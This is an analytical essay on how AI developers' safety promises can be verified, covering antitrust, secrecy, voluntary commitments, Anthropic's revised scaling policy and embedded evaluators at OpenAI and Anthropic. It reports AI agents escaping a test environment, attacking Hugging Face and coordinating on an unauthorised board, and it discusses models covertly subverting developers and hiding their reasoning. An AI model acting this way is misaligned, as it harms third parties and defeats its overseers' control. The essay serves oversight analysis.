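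Exchanging information can be legally risky too. In 1964 the economist George Stigler pointed out that a cartel tends to collapse if its members can cut prices secretly, so they need to watch each other. Firms that pace together in Fudenberg and Koh's game need to do the same. Reporting through an inspector would reveal less than exchanging plans directly, but it would not make an illegal agreement legal, since competitors can also conspire through an intermediary. Even a public offer to slow down if others do the same might draw antitrust scrutiny, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated an invitation to collude as unlawful even when nobody accepted it.

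Companies can share some kinds of information with fairly little antitrust risk. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that developers could treat reports of incidents, misuse and flaws in their models similarly. Sharing release dates, training budgets or the pace of development is riskier. Developers can therefore share past failures more safely than future plans, although a joint slowdown would depend on sharing those plans.

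In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for developers to pace their work and for the US government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist said that his company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Anthropic and OpenAI may have been talking about different things, since discussing safety is much easier to defend than agreeing to limit the pace of development. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that some senators had tried earlier in the year to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill.

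Officials were mostly unconvinced. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for protection from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. The EU's antitrust chief argued that competition itself mitigates risk (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). Stanley Woodward of the Justice Department was more encouraging and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts it did not name. The survey, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), found almost no support for a congressional exemption but considerable support for agency guidance. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that kept competitors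 out.

Two of these experts suggested giving the guidance through business review letters. To get one, a company describes a planned arrangement to the Justice Department, which replies publicly on whether it currently intends to sue. This would make the terms of a pacing agreement public, much as Wilson's clarified rule required for treaties. But a letter does not stop private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses, so the subscribers' lawsuit could still go ahead. An exemption could prevent these suits, but it might also protect a real cartel.

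A government could avoid much of the problem by setting the limit itself. Developers that obey the same law need no agreement with each other, and each can show its plans to a regulator without showing them to rivals. The case for a waiver is therefore strongest while no such law exists, and for talks that include officials.

### When a company's secrets become the state's

Patell and Guest note that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have received US military awards of up to $200 million, and that foreign governments may believe American companies are closer to the state than they are. If a government classified a developer's most advanced work, outsiders would have trouble using the courts to examine it. In 1948 a US Air Force bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued for the accident report. The government said that releasing it would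 endanger national security, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. When the families obtained the report about half a century later, it showed that the plane had been poorly maintained and contained no details of the secret equipment.

A classified project inside a company could therefore combine the weaknesses of corporate and state secrecy. The government could keep evidence about the project out of court, and most legislators might not know it existed.

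Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's agreement, expects something like this by default. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that the deployment lag was typically three to nine months, and he predicts that a company with AGI would wait longer because it would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government shutdown. He also thinks the company would tell the president early, because a president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might stop it, while one who already knew about it would see the whistleblower as a traitor.

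Kokotajlo sees two dangers in this. A few dozen people, under pressure and with little outside criticism, would have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and he thinks they would probably get it wrong. Even if they got it right, a tiny group would control a system that could help them take over the government. He proposes that developers publish the capabilities of their internal models once the models passed certain scores, and keep an up-to-date public argument for why those models were safe. Employees could criticise the safety argument without asking permission, and at least ten thousand outside researchers would have monitored access to the models, though the weights would stay secret.

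He compares such a project to the Manhattan Project, which was hidden from Congress but not from Soviet spies. The comparison is largely accurate. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated war spending, asked about a mysterious plant in Washington State but dropped the matter at the secretary of war's request. A few congressional leaders learned the project's purpose in 1944, but most members voted for the money without knowing what it was for. Although spies got through, the Soviet Union might have learned more without the secrecy.

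Kokotajlo used to believe that openness would make rivals race harder, but he now thinks they will race about as hard as they can regardless. If he is right, publicity does little harm. But if some rivals are holding back because they don't know how far ahead the leader is, an announcement could end their restraint. One reader raised a different objection, that whoever chooses the system's goals holds the power, whether or not the public is watching. On this view, telling the government just moves control from the company's leaders to the president, and no existing institution could give humanity as a whole a real say. This may be too pessimistic, since a public that knows about a project can at least oppose it in court or at an election, but the objection does show that disclosure needs someone with the power to act on it.

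### How could the United States prove its restraint?

Patell and Guest examine a promise that a government with powerful AI might make to its rivals. They suppose that the United States might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way against any opponent indefinitely. They doubt that this is certain or even possible, but a rival that feared for its survival might still attack first. The United States could reduce this danger by showing that it would not use that power to destroy other states.

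A country that wins the race may have less reason to keep its promises, because a penalty that would hurt it today may be trivial once it has outgrown everyone else. Its government's intentions also change as new people take office, and power may change the people already there. A rival with full access to today's cabinet meetings would therefore not learn much about what the government would do after winning.

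Making sacrifices does not prove that a government is peaceful. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 40 to a restrained government, and 100 to an aggressive one that plans to dominate its rivals afterwards. The aggressive government would make any sacrifice that the restrained one would make to look peaceful. A deposit that the government forfeits only if it attacks works better. If domination is worth 60, a deposit worth more than 60 makes restraint the better choice. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many American AI chips in another country, where the United States could use them remotely and the host could destroy them if the United States broke its commitment. But the deposit might need to be enormous, and an aggressive government might try to seize it.

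They also propose changes to American institutions:

- The Defense Department could stop using waived reporting for weapons developed with AI.
- Congress could set a fixed deadline for late reports on covert action, in place of the present "timely fashion".
- Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, including one that lasts less than a week or involves no soldiers.

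A foreign government could read these rules without learning any military secrets. It would know that more people had to hear of an attack beforehand and could object. But Patell and Guest are unsure whether American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, so the audience costs might be small. The changes could also alarm rivals by suggesting that new weapons were coming soon.

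The most reassuring promise would be that American AI systems could not help with such an attack. To believe it, a rival would have to confirm that every known system was unable to help or would refuse, and that there were no secret systems. Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is very hard to prove if everyone is certain that the United States will gain the advantage. If rivals are unsure, several modest measures together might be enough to keep them from attacking.

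### When the developer doesn't know either

Courts, legislators and inspectors can extract a secret only if someone inside knows it, but developers often cannot explain why their own models behave as they do. Kokotajlo points out that rockets sometimes explode even though engineers can simulate launches using well-understood physics. AI researchers have no equivalent laws for predicting what goals a model will acquire in training, and he argues that they cannot reliably measure those goals afterwards. A developer that promised its model would never deceive users could therefore publish every internal memo and still not know whether it was keeping the promise.

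The problem grows when AI systems do the company's work. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their closed environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight report that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. Minutes of OpenAI's meetings could not have explained the attack, because no executive had decided on it. The messages are better evidence, but someone reading one a minute would need about 29 forty-hour weeks to finish. A model's stated reasons also may not be what produced its behaviour.

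Outsiders in this position need to experiment on the system as well as read about it, which is one reason Kokotajlo wants thousands of researchers to have access. Developers can also make promises that do not depend on understanding the model, such as that no AI agent will start a training run until a named employee approves it. An inspector could check this by comparing the approvals with the training logs, even if nobody could explain why the agent had proposed the run.

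## Have AI developers kept the promises they made in public?

Frontier developers have been making safety promises to governments and the public since 2023. They broke some of these promises where outsiders could not see. Other promises were worded too loosely for anyone to say what would count as a breach, and in one prominent case the developer openly withdrew its promise. Transparency is the natural remedy only for hidden breaches, so it matters how many of the failures were hidden.

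### What the White House scores measure

By July 2024 sixteen companies had signed the eight voluntary commitments that the White House first announced a year earlier. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks and protect model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a study by researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. The scores are based on evidence that each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

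The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple, the last to sign, scored 13. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (One of the study's tables gives Palantir full marks here instead of zero, which would raise the average to 23 per cent.)

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its commitment. Only one of the eight commitments, on reporting what models can do, required companies to publish anything. A company could protect its model weights well and publish nothing about it, since describing its security might help a thief. The researchers accept this but point out that at least one company had published something on each of the three security indicators,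 so the others could probably say more without danger.

High scores also need careful interpretation, because they are based on the companies' own documents. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some exploitation. The companies averaged 92 per cent on watermarking AI-generated sound and images, partly because companies that don't make audio or image models passed automatically.

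The wording also made it hard to judge whether companies had kept their commitments. Companies promised to "protect children" and advance privacy, but nobody specified how much of either would be enough. The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier, so a company that stayed behind the leaders could have argued that they covered nothing it built. For companies that joined in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best.

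### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. It promised this work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the next four years. In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left.

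Days later Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) that the team had never received close to the promised share. His half-dozen sources said that the company's quarterly budget gave the team much less and that senior managers routinely rejected its requests for more. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and described an approach that put more weight on testing models under development. That may have been a reasonable research decision, but it did not explain what had happened to the promised computing power.

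OpenAI's promise was also vaguer than it sounded. According to one source, nobody told the team whether it would get 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could not have missed the target before 2027. Disbanding the team made that interpretation hard to defend, though OpenAI could still have spent the computing power on similar research elsewhere. At 5 per cent a year, the team should have received about 4 per cent by May 2024. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent. That figure is second-hand, and it is unclear what total it is a percentage of.

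An auditor could have settled the matter with a definition of the 20 per cent and a record of the chip-hours the team used. Neither would have revealed any research, and the auditor would not have needed to know what managers said when they turned the team down. Instead, the evidence came from people who spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares.

Most of these people said that the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, in which Sutskever had taken part, but one said that it had existed from the start. Internal records might show whether managers were punishing Sutskever's team, had other priorities or had too few chips. Whatever the reason, OpenAI fell short unless it had always planned to deliver most of the computing power at the end.

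### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were easier to check because they mainly required companies to publish a document. Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework with the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

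Twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Anyone could see which companies were late, but the governments that had collected the promises had no way to penalise them.

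Companies that published on time had not necessarily committed to much. Each company chose its own thresholds, so it could set them high or describe them vaguely and keep its promise without ever holding a model back. It could also revise them later, as Google DeepMind did when it removed the 2x figure from its definition of accelerated research.

A promise that only a government can check may go unmet without the public knowing. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from the following April that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute this access. The institute knew which companies had let it in but could not compel the others, and the public did not find out until a journalist reported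 it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor does not have similar ones. METR, an evaluation organisation, recommended such a clause in 2023 because cautious companies might otherwise slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead. Under METR's conditions, a company would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, including lobbying for regulation. If it then carried on, it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe.

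OpenAI's April 2025 framework contains a version of this clause. It lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's clause has widened over time. The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is the company's safety framework.

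| Version | When Anthropic could go ahead without the full safeguards | What it would tell others |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | In an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop | Its case for doing so, as publicly as possible, after consulting governments |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | If another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, so that Anthropic would add little risk | That the overall risk was serious; it would also press the US government to regulate |
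| 3.0 (February 2026) | Normally, unless Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its close competitors have strong safeguards | Its reasons, in a regular report on risk |

The last row applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Anthropic has promised to delay such a model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

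A conditional promise can be sound. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep pacing only because each will stop if the other does, and AI Lab Watch recommends promises that take effect once everyone else has joined in. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy required the company to keep its safeguards unless it could point to a careless rival, but version 3.0, adopted in 2026, lets it go ahead unless it has good evidence about all its rivals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that the company will often lack the information to assess them. Competitors hide their best models for months, so a rival's secrecy can now be enough to release Anthropic from its promise. Outsiders also cannot see what Anthropic knows about its rivals, which makes it hard for them to say that the promise has taken effect.

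### Anthropic takes back its promise to pause

From 2023, Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause training or delay a release whenever it lacked the safeguards its models required. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot follow the recommendations alone. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against people who want help with chemical and biological weapons, but protecting model weights from a major state's hackers, which the old policy would have required for more capable models, is now only a recommendation.

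In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused and the others did not, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds had turned out to be unclear. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial did not settle the question. Anthropic also said that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that some of the safeguards might be impossible without their help. Futurism quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training.

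Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent if-then commitments, joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he argues that rigid promises can bind a company to the wrong actions, because nobody in 2023 could foresee what would be needed. He also thought the old policy was distorting Anthropic's risk assessments. Staff had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the company would then face enormous costs or a pause. A strict promise not to train past capability level T would put the same pressure on the people who test for T. That pressure would be greatest when the promise mattered most, and outsiders who saw only the final test score would miss it.

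Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to think Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Oliver Habryka, a critic who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in the forum's discussion of Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He now says he meant only that the policy stated its limits clearly, not that Anthropic could never change them.

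In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that others will find it harder to trust the company in future. Another critic wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise to pause. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. Mowshowitz and Habryka think Anthropic was right to drop an unworkable promise rather than pause merely because it had said it would, but that it should still face consequences for having made the promise.

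Hobbes held that only new facts could release a person from a covenant, which supports the critics. Anthropic already had less careful competitors in 2023 and expected to have more, and Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery either. The blurred thresholds are a better excuse, because Anthropic learned about them by trying to apply the policy. But they are mainly a reason to write better thresholds or to be more cautious near them.

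Other observers were more sympathetic. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft, said Anthropic believed it needed to "shift into triage mode" because safety methods were not keeping up with capabilities. Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest statement to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They still worry that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

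Anthropic published the new text with an explanation on the day it took effect. By the end of May it had issued three more versions, each posted with a marked-up comparison to the previous one. Zhu found that developers often omit material changes when they describe their own revisions, and a marked-up copy makes those omissions much easier to notice.

Anthropic also promised to reveal more of its reasoning by publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The report will explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models, including some it uses only internally, justify the dangers. Most of its staff can read the report without redactions. Anthropic has therefore replaced a promise about its conduct with a promise to disclose some of its reasoning. Readers may learn much more about why it went ahead with a model, but they no longer have a stated threshold for judging when it should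 have stopped.

Outsiders also depend heavily on what Anthropic chooses to tell them. Anthropic must show an outside reviewer a nearly complete report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic's leaders and trustees decide whether both conditions hold. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could instead have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or a board vote before deploying models above a certain capability. Outsiders could check such promises fairly easily if they were worded more precisely than OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge.

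### What outsiders can confirm about a kept promise

Anthropic kept a commitment in its old policy when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Before the release, its testers could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons, so the company applied the stricter safeguards that the policy required in such cases. Outsiders could confirm part of this by trying to get past the filters that block dangerous questions, and Anthropic paid people who succeeded.

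They could not test the other part, the security of the weights. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against certain insiders. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the time of the release, accused the company of weakening its promises without drawing attention to the change. Karnofsky recalls that even the staff disagreed about whether the standard was supposed to stop a skilled employee who already had access to the weights. Anthropic kept its promise about the filters in public view. Whether it kept the security promise depends on which version of the standard is used and how the people applying it understood it.

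Outsiders can easily see that a developer has delayed a model, but it is hard for them to tell why. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of a model whose weights anyone would be able to download, saying that it needed more safety tests. The delay was visible because OpenAI had already said when to expect the model. But a company might also hold a model back because it performs badly, costs too much to run or would compare poorly with a competitor's. OpenAI released the model in August with an account of how it had tried to train a dangerous version. Outside researchers could repeat that attempt because they had the weights, but they cannot run such tests on a model that a developer never releases.

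In August 2026 OpenAI said that it had paused AI training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI* page. Pausing puts a company at a disadvantage in a race, so the pause is some evidence of OpenAI's priorities. But outsiders learned of the pause from OpenAI and had to rely on its account of how long it lasted and what it covered. A power meter like those Kimpson and colleagues studied could have confirmed that the machines had stopped large-scale training, but not why they had stopped.

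To check the reason for a delay, an outsider would need the test result that triggered it, the rule that applied and proof that both existed before the decision. A developer could prove the timing by publishing a hash of the documents when staff wrote them and later showing the documents to an auditor. The auditor would need a record of the discussion that led to the decision only if the rule left the decision to somebody's judgement.

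Developers have good reason to announce the releases they delay and very little reason to announce the ones they should have delayed but didn't. A list of publicised pauses could therefore make a developer look more faithful to its promises than it is, even if every item is true. To correct for this, an auditor would have to examine every case in which a test came close to a threshold, including those after which the company carried on.

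### When everyone can see and nobody can punish

For OpenAI's pledge of computing power, loose wording and a private budget kept the chance of proof (p in the inequality p × L > G) low. Better records would have raised it, and might have changed how managers treated the team's requests. But for the companies that missed the Seoul deadline, and for Anthropic when it withdrew its promise to pause, p was already as high as it could be. They lost some trust and received some bad press, while Anthropic believed that it could lose its place among the leading developers if it paused. If Anthropic had shown outsiders the minutes of the meetings where it decided on the rewrite, they would have learned more about its motives, but the old promise would have been no harder to abandon.

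More recent promises still mostly raise the chance that a broken promise can be proved. In September 2026, leading developers pledged to admit embedded evaluators or signed a voluntary White House accord on outside auditors, but neither commitment sets a penalty for backing out. Statutes such as California's SB 53 have begun to increase the loss a developer faces after such proof by making it unlawful to ignore its published framework, though the developer can still rewrite the framework.

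## What can an evaluator inside the company confirm?

A developer that reports on its own safety chooses what to leave out. Readers of Anthropic's Risk Reports, or of OpenAI's account of its August pause, cannot tell what is missing. Publishing everything would solve this but would give away secrets and make staff less frank. The main alternative is delegated inspection.

Outside evaluators have tested AI models for years. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and little time, which makes their results less reliable.

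### Amodei's proposal and Altman's pledge

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on every frontier developer to give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". These embedded evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, and would report incidents. They would also help assess alignment, or whether models do what their developers intend, both during and after training. Anthropic would admit such a team whatever its competitors did, and Amodei wanted governments to require other developers to do the same.

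He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. The models of pacing support this, since a rival needs to learn early about AI models that only insiders can see. But Amodei defines pacing as taking "adequate time" to make models safe, with evaluators confirming that a company has done so. An evaluator can confirm a date or a test score by looking it up, but may disagree with the company about how much time is adequate.

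Sam Altman pledged on the same day, 12 September 2026, that OpenAI would do this too. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. OpenAI described the relevant clause as an agreement to "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is a much weaker promise, because a company could keep it by hiring a firm to review some documents for a week, while an evaluator with employee-like access could stay and follow up anything unexpected.

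### What counts as good access?

Six days after Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter has five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent. The developer should not own them, give them other significant business or make any payment depend on what they find.
- Each developer should admit several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree.
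- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak freely to the company's board. The redaction process should have a time limit and should protect only such things as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- The developer should not be able to retaliate against an unflattering report, for example by suing or by cutting off the evaluator's funding.
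- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

Several signatories work for organisations that do evaluations, so they have an interest in better terms and know from experience which terms cause trouble.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, starts from the claims an evaluator should check. It had already argued that testing only the finished model is not enough to detect scheming, and that outsiders should examine the training run, including earlier versions of the model, what the training rewarded and how the developer responded to warning signs. For its work at OpenAI it chose four claims about "subversion", where a model covertly works against its developer:

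1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model were planning it, its reasoning would give it away.

Each claim is specific enough for evidence to refute it, which makes a vague conclusion hard to justify. The claims also depend on each other. An evaluator who finds no subversion in the records can conclude little unless the fourth claim is true, because a model might have hidden any subversion. Under this design, an evaluator can test only the claims that someone thought to write down.

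OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is mainly about sound testing. According to OpenAI's summary in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, an assessment should disclose which system the evaluators tested, what tools it could use, how they tried to draw out its abilities, what resources they had and how they checked the results. These disclosures would expose a low-effort test for capability level T. They would not help if the company had refused to let the evaluator test the right model, which is the sort of problem the Forum's letter addresses.

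### The agreements OpenAI signed

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations it calls assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Its four claims about subversion | Six people for four months; agreed models and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward); probably also the system that monitors AI agents | One training run; a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
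| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. But it promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

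Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of what Altman had pledged. He noted that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the White House Accord but not the pledge, and he took the omission as a sign that the company was retreating from the pledge.

In OpenAI's favor, its assessors will see source code, training data and unreleased models, which few outsiders have seen before. "Employee-like" is a loose term, because employees do not all have the same access. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Assessors can also ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

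Still, almost any employee can ask a colleague a question without telling the company, but if someone not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These restrictions would matter a great deal to someone checking the promise about T and S. Staff who thought their managers had rushed a test for T might say so in a message to a colleague, but would hesitate to tell an outsider if they knew the company would hear of it.

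Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers will at least know that a gap exists. But the rule gives OpenAI a good deal of control over evidence from insiders, and former insiders were the best source on the purpose of the Soviet laboratories and on the computing power OpenAI had promised its superalignment team.

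Mowshowitz is therefore right that the agreements do not fulfil the pledge. It is less certain that OpenAI has abandoned the pledge, because Altman apparently set no deadline and OpenAI calls this a first phase. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. He knew the work well, but OpenAI had recently fired him. The company has probably kept the weaker promise it made under the Accord.

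### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can criticise these in public without revealing what they cover.

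This comes close to the Forum's fifth condition, except that customers' data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture are off limits. The architecture could be relevant to safety, since some designs might let a model reason without writing its thoughts down.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is creating two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in that tier. A few days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic seems to have conceded more to METR as the talks went on, and an evaluator with a weaker reputation might not have got the same terms.

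A separate METR project, begun before Amodei's essay, better shows what deep access can produce. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It saw training data, test scores of unreleased models and estimates of progress, and it interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 on the same index because it included newer models that outsiders could not see.

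METR also used its access to check one of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic's August Risk Report covered the models the company had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. As Karnofsky observed of Anthropic's old policy, staff who test for a threshold have a reason not to find that a model has crossed it. METR had no such reason and was free to publish its doubts.

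Even so, METR could say only that the threshold had plausibly been crossed. Thresholds for the speed of research depend on the baseline. Anthropic's definition of a "highly capable" model uses the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024, while METR's comparison starts in 2024, and METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a promise is unclear, an evaluator inside the company can see all the data and still be unable to tell whether a threshold has been crossed.

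Readers can check very little of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the acceleration would give others a roadmap for going faster. His argument is reasonable, but it means that the evidence is likely to stay secret when the findings are most worrying. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

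### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's inquiry into the July attack on Hugging Face was much shorter and took place at OpenAI during a crisis. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days there. They wrote a report and raised questions about the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. Their evidence, as described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was the contents of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

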